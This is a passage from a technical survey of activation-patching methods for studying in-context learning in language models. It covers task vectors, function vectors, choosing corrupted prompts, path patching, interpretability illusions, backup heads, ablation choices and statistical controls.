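The worked example is flawed because both prompts end in "The waiter shouted at us!". At a middle or late layer, the state at the final arrow may already contain the answer 0. Copying that state would then raise the logit of 0 in the recipient even if the state contained nothing about the task. The recovery of 0.75 could therefore come from copying either the task or the answer.

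Changing the donor's query can show whether the patch copies an answer or a task. If the donor ends in "A charming little café.", its answer under the sentiment task is 1, while the recipient's is 0. Copying the answer pushes the recipient towards 1, and copying the sentiment task pushes it towards 0. But one donor query isn't enough with only two labels, because 1 is also the recipient's answer under the punctuation task, so a copied answer would look like the rival task. The researcher has to repeat the patch with some donor queries whose answer is 0 and others whose answer is 1. The effect stays the same across these queries if the patch copies the task, and reverses if it copies the answer.

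The copied state can carry information about the donor's query as well as the task, so Hendel and colleagues ended the donor prompt with a dummy query. In their illustration, the donor prompt pairs foods with colours and ends with "Plum", while the recipient asks about "Corn". They had tried blocking attention to the donor's query, but this worked poorly. In their main test, they also removed all the examples from the recipient so that its later layers could not get the task from them. Todd and colleagues averaged the state over many donor prompts, which is another safeguard because the answers to different queries largely cancel out. The average can still include a preference for a type of output, such as French words.

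Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a neater solution for the ABA and ABB rules, in which the donor and the recipient have different rules but the same answer:

| Run | Rule in the examples | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | ABA | river, stone | river |
| Donor | ABB | stone, river | river |
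| Recipient with the donor's rule | ABB | river, stone | stone |

Neither run on its own leads to "stone". A patch that copies the answer leaves the recipient at "river", so a move towards "stone" is evidence that the patch has transferred the rule. The score measures this move:

s = [logit(stone) − logit(river)] in the patched run − [logit(stone) − logit(river)] in the unpatched run.

Yang and colleagues used a second set of prompts, which kept the rule the same but swapped the words of the query, to find the parts of the model that carry the specific word. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, information about the rule had its effect at the last word of each example in early layers and at the final position in intermediate layers. Information about the specific word also had its effect at the final position, but in later layers.

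This distinction matters for Wessel's result because those donors had the same query words as the recipient. Nine of the 16 copied heads were "retrieval heads", which carry the specific word to be output. Copying only these heads produced the right answer 17.5% of the time for ABA and 42.5% for ABB. Wessel takes the ABA figure as evidence against simple copying of the answer, but the ABB figure is consistent with a good deal of copying. A stricter test copied only the other seven heads, the "symbolic induction heads", from donors that shared no words with the recipient. This produced 23% ABA answers and 36.5% ABB answers, compared with 31% and 41.5% when the words matched. The heads therefore carry the rule, though less strongly than one would conclude from the headline figures of 56% and 72.5%.

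If the queries differ, a researcher can also predict the entire output distribution. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) used small transformers that had to infer the probabilities of moving between states from sequences in which each state depends on the one before it. The researchers copied an attention layer's output from one batch of sequences into another. They then compared the result with an ideal predictor that infers the probabilities from the donor's sequence and applies them to the recipient's current state. In one model, the comparison indicated that the later parts of the network identified the probabilities from the copied vector alone.

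Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, used different queries for the opposite purpose, to trace an answer from one set of label words to another. If the donor's labels are "true" and "false" and the recipient's are "cat" and "dog", patching in a donor state that represents "true" should make the recipient output "cat". They chose pairs in which the recipient's own answer was "dog" and counted how often patching flipped it to "cat". The donor's query did not appear in the recipient prompt, so the recipient could not produce the predicted answer by solving that query itself. They compared this flip rate with a baseline in which both prompts used "true" and "false".

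### What the corrupted prompt decides

Patching can detect only information that differs between the donor and the recipient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, whereas patching in activations from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt shows where it handles the language. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) used two versions of the corrupted prompt for multiple-choice questions. One changed the letter of the correct option to test how the model connects an option to its letter, and the other changed the option's content to test how the model chooses the option.

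For few-shot prompts, the choice determines how much of the examples' influence the patch can restore.

| Recipient prompt | What it shares with the clean prompt | What a patch can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Same examples with shuffled labels | Inputs, label words and format | Information that depends on the pairing of inputs and labels |
| Same labels with unrelated inputs | Label words and format | The pairing, and the kind of input |
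| Same inputs labelled by the rival task | Inputs, label words, format, and the presence of a rule | Only what distinguishes the two rules |
| Examples of an unrelated task | Often only the layout | The rule, the kind of input and the allowed outputs |
| No examples | Only the query | Everything the examples contribute, including the format |

Todd and colleagues shuffled the labels. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) illustrate how to replace the inputs instead. In their antonym prompt, "Hot → Cold" and "Big → Small" become "House → Cold" and "Eagle → Small", so the outputs stay the same but are no longer the opposites of the inputs.

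Shuffling the labels can leave much of the information about the task in the prompt. Todd and colleagues tested six tasks, including antonyms and translation, on queries that the models got right after ten correctly labeled examples. With shuffled labels, GPT-J still answered 39.1% of these queries correctly, compared with 5.5% with no examples. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the figures were 52.3% and 8.2%. The shuffled examples still showed the models what sort of words to produce, which is consistent with Min and colleagues' experiments with random labels. A head that carries only the information "answer in French" will therefore seem unimportant when patched into a run with shuffled labels, because that run already has this information. The same head might have a large effect when patched into a run with no examples or with examples of another task.

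Prompts with shuffled labels are good for finding where the model stores the pairing of inputs with labels, while prompts with examples of another task are better for finding everything that makes up the task. A large effect with examples of another task is weaker evidence that the model has inferred the intended rule, because the patch may have restored only the label words. The most specific test of whether the model inferred sentiment or punctuation compares prompts that contain the same reviews and the same labels, 0 and 1, but pair them differently.

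Shuffling the labels in a short prompt also requires care. There are six ways to assign two 1s and two 0s to the four reviews in the example. One gives the sentiment labels, one gives the punctuation labels, and two more reverse one rule each. Only the remaining two match each rule on half of the lines. A researcher who shuffled at random could therefore get a recipient that demonstrates the rival task when it was meant to be neutral.

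Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words with similar ones, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". In a test of where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced peaks in the patching effect two to five times as high as replacement did. In a second test, the two methods identified different attention heads. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, and they recommend replacement because it gives the model an ordinary prompt.

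### Sufficient and necessary parts

Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, given everything else in the corrupted run. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and stress that they are not symmetric. If two attention heads contribute to the answer, the model may need both, for example because one carries the task and the other carries the mood of the review. Alternatively, either head may be enough because both carry the task.

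| How the heads work together | Restore one head in the corrupted run | Corrupt one head in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | No effect | The answer changes |
| Either one is enough | The correct answer returns | No effect |

A researcher who ran only one of these tests could miss both heads. The second kind of redundancy occurs in real models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to". It found "backup" heads that start copying the missing name to the output when the researchers disable the heads that normally copy it.

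Patching a site can be sufficient to restore the answer even if the model inferred the task elsewhere and the site only carries that information forward. For example, an activation saved at layer 20 of a clean run depends on what the model computed in the first 19 layers, so the model may have inferred the task much earlier, perhaps at other positions in the prompt.

Researchers can also test whether a component is necessary by ablating it, which needs no second prompt. The simplest method sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the output's usual average. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results and used averages instead. An average removes whatever varies among the prompts used to compute it and keeps whatever they share, so the choice of these prompts matters as much as the choice of a corrupted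 prompt. Their test sentences always repeat one name, and averaging over such sentences would have preserved that fact, so they averaged over sentences with three different names. Similarly, averaging over many sentiment prompts would remove the details of particular reviews but keep the information that the task is sentiment. To remove the task information, a researcher would have to average over prompts for different tasks or prompts with shuffled labels.

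Scores for the two kinds of test can be easy to confuse. In the recovery formula above, a score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the clean behaviour. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), which applies patching to models that rate how good a text is, uses 1 to mean that the patch completely removed the model's original preference.

Patching activations into a neutral prompt gives more direct evidence than ablation of which task the model inferred, because a particular wrong answer can point to a particular rival task. If ablating a component lowers accuracy, the model needed that component, but the component might carry the task, the format or the query's content.

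### Patching single paths and parts of attention

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of the site, so it doesn't show whether a head that affects the answer writes to the output directly or influences another head that does. Path patching, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced, separates these cases. The researcher chooses a sending head and a receiving component, runs the original prompt, and replaces the sender's output with its output on a different prompt, but only along paths that reach the receiver without passing through other attention heads. Everything after the receiver then runs normally. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed this into a formal method for stating and testing hypotheses about which connections in a network produce a behaviour.

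The receiver can be as specific as one head's query vector, which helps determine where the head attends. In GPT-2 small, Wang, Variengien and colleagues patched the paths into the query vectors of the heads that copy the name. They found four heads that affect the answer by shifting the copying heads' attention away from the repeated name. In a few-shot prompt, the same method could show whether a head that carries information about the task affects the answer directly or changes what another head attends to in the query review.

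Wang and colleagues adapted these methods to few-shot prompts in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. They replaced the query vector at the final position, the examples' keys or the examples' values, one at a time. Changing the query vector or the keys changes which examples a head attends to, while changing the values changes what information it gets from them. If a head attends much more to "go → went" than to "put → put", replacing the keys can show whether the difference comes from the examples' own representations.

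They also cut attention between examples. Each token can then attend only to tokens in its own example or in the query, except for the final position, which can attend to the whole prompt. Comparing this version with the intact model shows what attention between examples contributes. For instance, the intact model can use an earlier "go → went" when it processes "put → put", but the cut model can't. A stricter cut lets the final position attend to only one example and the query, which isolates that example's contribution.

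Combining the two methods shows how the gain comes about. Let F be the accuracy with which the task information taken from the final position makes the model do the task on a bare query. Wang and colleagues measured F four times, taking the query vectors and keys (QK) from either the cut or the intact model, and likewise the values (V). With 0 for cut and 1 for intact, the share of the gain due to QK is

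φ(QK) = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)].

The first bracket is the effect of restoring QK when the values come from the cut model, and the second is the effect when the values come from the intact model. Suppose accuracy is 40% with QK and the values both from the cut model, 60% with only QK restored, 45% with only the values restored, and 70% with both restored. QK then accounts for ½ × 20 + ½ × 25 = 22.5 points of the 30-point gain, and the values account for the other 7.5. In this invented case, reading earlier examples would help mainly by changing which examples the model attends to.

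## When does a patching result mislead?

A patch can change a model's answer without revealing how the model normally reaches it. The inserted activation may trigger a computation that never runs on ordinary prompts. When a component is removed, others may compensate and hide the effect. A weak result can also look strong if the researcher reports only favorable prompts and layers.

### Activations the model would never produce

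Copying the whole residual stream at the final arrow inserts a vector that the model produced for another prompt. Many experiments intervene less naturally, by replacing part of a vector, adding the difference between two averages, or multiplying a direction by a large factor. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric reason why the resulting vector can fall outside the model's normal range. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

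Such departures are harmless if later layers ignore them. They mislead if they activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. In one of their examples, a small network reads an activation (a, b, c, d) with three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The model answers A if any unit is above zero and B otherwise. To change its answer from B to A, a researcher adds the average A activation minus the average B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

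| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention appears completely successful because both answers flip, but the first flip comes entirely from u₃, which is zero for every natural activation. Patching in an average, as Todd and colleagues did, can also mislead, because the average may behave unlike any of the activations behind it. Here, the average of the two natural A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), leaves all three units at zero, so the network answers B.

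Grant and colleagues found that three common methods push activations outside their natural range in trained models, though they stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods. They recommend reporting the size of the departure and repeating the intervention in several contexts, because a patch that is harmless in one context can change the answer in another. They also trained interventions to stay close to natural activations. On an artificial dataset, this cut the measured departure from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy, but a smaller departure doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

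### The subspace illusion

The problem is harder to notice when a researcher patches a single direction within an activation. If v is a direction of length 1, h the recipient's activation and h′ the donor's, the patch is

h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

It changes how far the activation extends along v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can control the output through a direction the model doesn't use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden numbers and then an output:

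(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

The number h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The number h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

Suppose the recipient has x = 1 and the donor has x = 5, and we patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂ and leaves out h₃. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) for the recipient and (5, 0, 5) for the donor. The patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the recipient, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's. The difference in h₁ determined the size of the patch, and the patch moved h₂ away from zero.

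Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied, where the correct answer is the name mentioned only once. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect. The direction was meant to represent the order in which the two names appear. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names, and how often it flipped the answer. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the incorrect name on average.

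| Patched part | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

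The MLP direction had a sizeable effect although patching the whole MLP had none in the desired direction. Most of that effect disappeared without the part that cannot influence the layer's output. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so the researchers removed the part that the main name-copying heads don't read.)

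Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many numbers, and they argue that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. In the copying network, the obviously right direction is (0, 0, 1), which touches only h₃. The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5. Stretching that part back to length 1 gives 5 again, but so does doing the same for the supposedly illusory direction. The test therefore fails to separate the two directions in this network, with or without stretching.

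Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. But a model can lose about half its logit difference without changing its answer, as when its probability for the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so three such shifts together would change the answer. Their strongest evidence is that they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that finding an effective direction is weak evidence about what the layer learned.

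The two groups agree on the practical point. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, a trained direction flipped about 70% of answers when patched in the residual stream and 4% when patched in the MLP. They also criticise a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on recalled facts, for training and testing each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction trained that way may only make the model output one particular answer. A researcher who trains a direction to switch a model from sentiment to punctuation therefore needs to test it on new reviews, and should compare it with a patch of the whole component.

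### Fitting an algorithm to any network

Trained directions are part of a broader approach called causal abstraction. The researcher writes an algorithm with intermediate steps, matches each step to part of the model's activations, and swaps the matched parts between prompts. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

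Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this score means little if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. Under fairly mild assumptions, such as that no layer loses information about the input, any network can be matched to any algorithm. In experiments on the same kind of name-completion task, they reached 100% with language models whose weights were still random. Simple linear matchings came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

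The proof shows that a matching exists, but not that a researcher could learn it from limited data. The random models show that learning one can be feasible. Plain activation patching avoids the problem because it trains nothing. For methods that train a matching, running the same search on an untrained model shows how much of the score the search alone can produce.

### When other components compensate

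Ablation can mislead in the opposite way, by making an important component look unimportant. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later backup head adds 1.5 only when the first head's signal is missing. Removing the first head lowers the logit difference by just 0.5. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues that found this backup behaviour in large language models. The backup name-copying heads in GPT-2 small are another example. A later head that suppresses can have a similar effect. If it subtracts half of whatever the first head adds, removing the first head lowers the logit difference by 1 rather than 2.

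Path patching can separate the head's direct effect on the output from the response of later heads. Another control is to remove the suspected backup too. If the two components contribute independently, removing both should have an effect close to the sum of their separate effects.

### Heads that support and heads that suppress

A group of heads can also look unimportant because its members have opposing effects. Han-yu Wang tested this in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), using three Pythia models (410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters). Each prompt gave four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, labelled A or B by a hidden rule, and then a fifth pair to label. The four "hierarchical" rules were that the first number exceeds 3, that the second exceeds 3, that their sum exceeds 7, and that the two are equal. The four "modular" rules were that the sum is divisible by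 2, by 3, by 5, and by 7.

Wang first selected heads whose contribution to the answer depended on the example labels. He then used pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules to measure how far each head's direct contribution moved the answer towards the one in the clean prompt. He classified heads that moved it at least 5% of the way as "writers", which support the correct answer, and heads that moved it at least 5% in the wrong direction as "cancellers", which suppress it. Across the six combinations of model and rule family, he found 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified in both families.

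He then set the outputs of each group to zero on 500 new prompts per combination. The shifts below are changes in the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong label, in nats (natural-log units).

| Rules and model | Shift without supporting heads | Shift without suppressing heads | Shift without both | Accuracy, intact model | Accuracy without suppressing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
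| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

In the first row, removing all 14 heads at once produced no change, which might have led a researcher to conclude that they don't matter. In every row, the joint effect is within 0.09 nats of the sum of the separate effects, so compensation between the groups was small. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points.

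Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effects would also have been misleading. On the hierarchical tasks, the 20 heads with the largest effects included 9 of the 14 suppressing heads but only 1 of the 27 supporting heads. On the modular tasks, they included 16 of the 27 supporting heads and 1 of the 13 suppressing heads.

The suppressing heads do use the examples. In each combination, Wang took the most strongly suppressing head and shuffled the information it drew from different positions, keeping its attention weights fixed. This removed 52% to 83% of the head's negative contribution. These heads also don't suppress correct answers on every task. In the 410M model, removing the group found on the hierarchical task lowered the score of correct antonyms by 1.56, so the same heads helped on antonyms.

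The accuracy figures call for caution because the models are small and 54.6% to 60.8% is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. A model could do as well by always answering B. This would score about 61% on the hierarchical tasks and 71% on the modular ones if the number pairs and rules occur equally often and B always marks a pair that fails the rule. In that case, some of the gain from removing heads could come from a shift towards the more common label.

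The examples also may not always determine which answer is correct. Wang's illustration labels (3, 5) and (4, 5) as A and (1, 2) and (2, 3) as B, and asks about (6, 3). The intended rule is that the sum exceeds 7, which gives A. But "the second number exceeds 3" also fits all four examples, and it gives B. A head that makes the correct answer less likely on such a prompt might be carrying the second rule. Testing this would require separating the prompts that settle the rule from those that don't.

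### Zero or mean ablation

Wang repeated the removals with mean ablation, which replaces each head's output with its average on the task. Each group's shift kept the same sign, but some conclusions changed. Removing both groups in the first row lowered the readout by 0.17 nats, whereas zeroing them had left it unchanged. For the 1B model on modular rules, zeroing the supporting heads cut accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%, but replacing their outputs with averages raised it to 63.4%.

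Replacing a head's output with its average keeps whatever the head does on every prompt, such as a constant push towards label A, whereas replacing it with zeros removes that too. An accuracy of 31.2% on a two-way task is well below chance, which suggests that the zeros biased the answers rather than only deleting information. Neither method is right for every question, so a result that holds under both is more convincing.

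### Averages and selected prompts

Zeroing both groups of heads in the 410M model lowered the average readout on modular rules by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 points. This can happen if, for example, three prompts have readouts of −0.1, −0.1 and +3, and the intervention changes them to +0.1, +0.1 and +2. The average then falls, but the number of correct answers rises from one to three.

An average can also mix prompts where an explanation works with prompts where it fails. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to compute "(P and Q) or R". One site in layer 7 seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange score of about 0.78. When they grouped the inputs by which swaps worked, the well-explained group consisted mostly of cases where "P and Q" was false. In those cases the answer is R, so a site that tracked only R looked as if it tracked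 the whole formula. Similarly, a site that carries only sentiment would appear to carry the punctuation task on every review where the sentiment and punctuation rules agree.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interventions support claims about effects over a set of prompts, but that claims about what one prompt would have produced under an intervention nobody ran are largely unverifiable.

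Many studies also keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. Li and colleagues do so to avoid confusing a failure of the explanation with a failure of the model. Wang classified heads using only pairs where changing the rule moved the readout by more than 0.5 nats, which left 96 to 121 of 200 pairs. These filters are reasonable for studying how a model does a task it has inferred correctly, but they can hide cases where it inferred a different one. Suppose a model treats 60 of 100 ambiguous prompts as sentiment tasks and 40 as punctuation tasks. If a researcher keeps only the prompts with correct sentiment answers, a recovery of 0.9 describes the 60 and leaves out the 40.

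### Searching many sites and reporting the best

If none of GPT-J's 448 attention heads mattered and a researcher tested each at the usual 5% significance level, about 22 would appear to matter by chance. Trying every layer at several patch strengths creates the same problem, because the best of many noisy scores usually overstates the true effect.

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) shows how many positive results a stricter procedure can eliminate. Shan measured how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations changed between two operations, such as "next" and "previous", on one set of symbols, then added that change to the activations while the model processed another set. Shan fixed 36 candidates and the rule for choosing layers in advance, chose the layers on one set of data, and tested them on another. After correction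 for the number of candidates, five passed on the first set and three on the second, but only one passed on both. That candidate transferred the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters. It beat a change taken from the wrong operation and 32 random vectors of the same length, and patches designed to change nothing had no effect.

Sample size matters as well. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a patching score as an estimate of an average over a stated set of prompts and interventions. For a score between 0 and 1, a margin of error ε with confidence 1 − δ requires at most

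n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent tests. For a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, this is 738. The formula assumes that the researcher fixes n beforehand. Someone who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good needs wider intervals, which Asiaee also provides.

### Controls for judging an experiment

- Compare the patch with a random vector of the same length, a vector from the wrong task, and a patch that should change nothing.
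- Check whether the patched activations stay within the range that ordinary prompts produce.
- For a trained direction, test it on new prompts, patch the whole component too, and repeat the search on an untrained model.
- Report ablations with both zeros and averages, and remove groups of heads separately as well as together.
- Measure direct effects to detect compensation by later components.
- Give results for each kind of prompt, including those where the rival task gives a different answer and those the model gets wrong.
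- Balance the labels, or compare accuracy with always giving the commonest one.
- Choose layers, heads and patch strengths on one set of prompts and report the score on another, with its margin of error.

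## Can a single vector carry a task from one prompt to another?

In 2023, two research groups showed that for many simple tasks, one vector taken from a prompt with examples can make a language model do the same task in a prompt without any. Hendel and colleagues copied the whole residual stream at the prompt's final arrow token and called it a task vector. Todd and colleagues added up the outputs of a few attention heads and called the sum a function vector. Later researchers found tasks that the model does correctly when it sees examples but that neither kind of vector transfers well.

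### Task vectors

Hendel and colleagues proposed that a model handles a few-shot prompt in two stages. It compresses the examples S into a vector θ that doesn't depend on the query, then applies θ to the query x without consulting the examples again. In symbols,

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S),

where T is the whole model, A is the stage that reads the examples and f is the stage that answers.

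This separation isn't obvious, because every layer of a transformer can attend to both the examples and the query. To enforce it, the researchers used a dummy query in the donor prompt and no examples in the recipient. They then patched the donor's state at the final arrow after layer L into the recipient. They chose L by accuracy on separate development data, and an intermediate layer worked best.

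They tested seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, on 18 tasks with one-token answers. The tasks covered letters and lists, translation, grammar and facts. On average, the vector kept about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, while the same bare prompts reached only 10–20% without it. This fits the criterion in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which counts a task vector as successfully formed if its accuracy is close to few-shot accuracy and above the accuracy without examples. But the results differed widely between tasks, as this selection of percentage accuracies shows.

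| Model and task | Query alone | Query with task vector | Query with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, country to capital | 17 | 84 | 86 |
| LLaMA 13B, present to past tense | 1 | 100 | 98 |
| LLaMA 13B, last item of a list | 7 | 70 | 92 |
| LLaMA 30B, first item of a list | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-J, next letter | 16 | 100 | 86 |
| GPT-J, upper to lower case | 0 | 46 | 100 |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 10 | 26 | 76 |

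The 98% for the first item of a list is weak evidence for the vector, because LLaMA 30B chose the first item 96% of the time without it. The same problem affects one of the experiments in which Hendel and colleagues put a vector for one task into a prompt demonstrating another. The "first item" vector overrode examples of choosing the last item, but it may have either installed the new task or only erased the old one, leaving the model to choose the first item by default.

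The experiment that switched verbs from the past tense to the "-ing" form avoids this problem. Without examples, all seven models scored 0% on the "-ing" task, so the vector must have supplied something that favoured that form.

Hendel and colleagues also converted task vectors directly into scores for output words. In LLaMA 13B, the 20 top-scoring words for French-to-English translation included "English" and "translate", neither of which appeared in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the same method gave mostly common words such as "in", "and" and "the". Task-related words among the top scorers can hint at which task a vector encodes, but a vector may still encode the task when no such words appear.

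### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues first tried a similar method. They averaged GPT-J's state at the end of many antonym prompts, then added the average to its state at layer 12 as it processed a prompt without examples. The model then gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. To find a more effective vector, they looked for the attention heads that bring task information to the final position.

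"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" ranked attention heads by average indirect effect, which measures how much patching a head's output helps restore the correct answer in prompts with shuffled labels. For GPT-J, this meant testing 448 heads on 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, or about 200,000 patched runs. The paper kept the top ten heads in GPT-J and up to 100 in larger models. These heads attended mainly to the example outputs.

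If A is the set of chosen heads and āₜ is a head's average output over clean prompts for task t, the function vector is

vₜ = Σ āₜ, summed over the heads a in A.

The researchers added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers:

h′ = h + vₜ.

Unlike a task vector, which overwrites the recipient's state, a function vector is added to that state. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation.

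| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels with vector | No examples | No examples with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, though Todd and colleagues got similar results for GPT-J without this filter. On 34 further tasks, with the vector and no examples in the prompt, accuracy was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2.

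The vector worked better with shuffled examples than with none, probably because shuffled examples still show the format and the kind of output. Searching for heads in shuffled prompts may have increased this difference by missing heads that carry only that information.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues inserted a word into five templates such as "When I think of x, I usually" and checked whether GPT-J produced its antonym within five tokens. It did so at most 2.7% of the time without the antonym vector and 46.0% to 67.7% of the time with it. With the French vector, GPT-J continued 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours".

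### How a function vector produces an answer

The same function vector makes the model answer "small" for "big" and "big" for "small", so it can't simply be shifting the representation of one word to that of its antonym. If adding v turned a word w into its antonym w′, adding v again would have to turn w′ back into w. That gives w + 2v = w, so v would be zero.

The vector also has almost no effect when added in late layers. If it acted directly on the output words, it should still work there. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a computation in later layers that produces the answer to each query.

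Part of the vector's effect may come from making certain words more likely. Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that matched the original only on the 100 output words it favoured most. With these substitutes, accuracy without examples fell from 48.2% to 4.8% on antonyms, but only from 83.2% to 58.1% on capitals. Much of the success on capitals could therefore come from making a set of city names more likely, while information already in the model links the country to one of them.

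Some function vectors can be combined by addition and subtraction. Adding the vector for "copy the last item" to the one for "give the capital of the first country", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item", should produce a vector for "give the capital of the last country". GPT-J did this task correctly 60% of the time with the combined vector, compared with 32% with ten examples and 15% with the task's own function vector. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where GPT-J scored 6% with the combined vector and 45% with ten examples. So the choice of item and the operation on it are separable in some tasks but not in all.

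### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Induction heads also attend to material from the examples, so function vectors might come from the same heads. Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in 12 models for both behaviours and compared the top 2% on each measure. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. However, function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

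Because of this correlation, when Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of one type in their main ablations, they kept those that also ranked near the top for the other type. When they didn't make this exception, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. When they did, removing induction heads had little effect in the larger models, but removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they hadn't used to score the heads.

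In the smallest model (70 million parameters), induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally, and the gap widened with model size. But the largest model had only 7 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in current models. The result also depends on the measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters.

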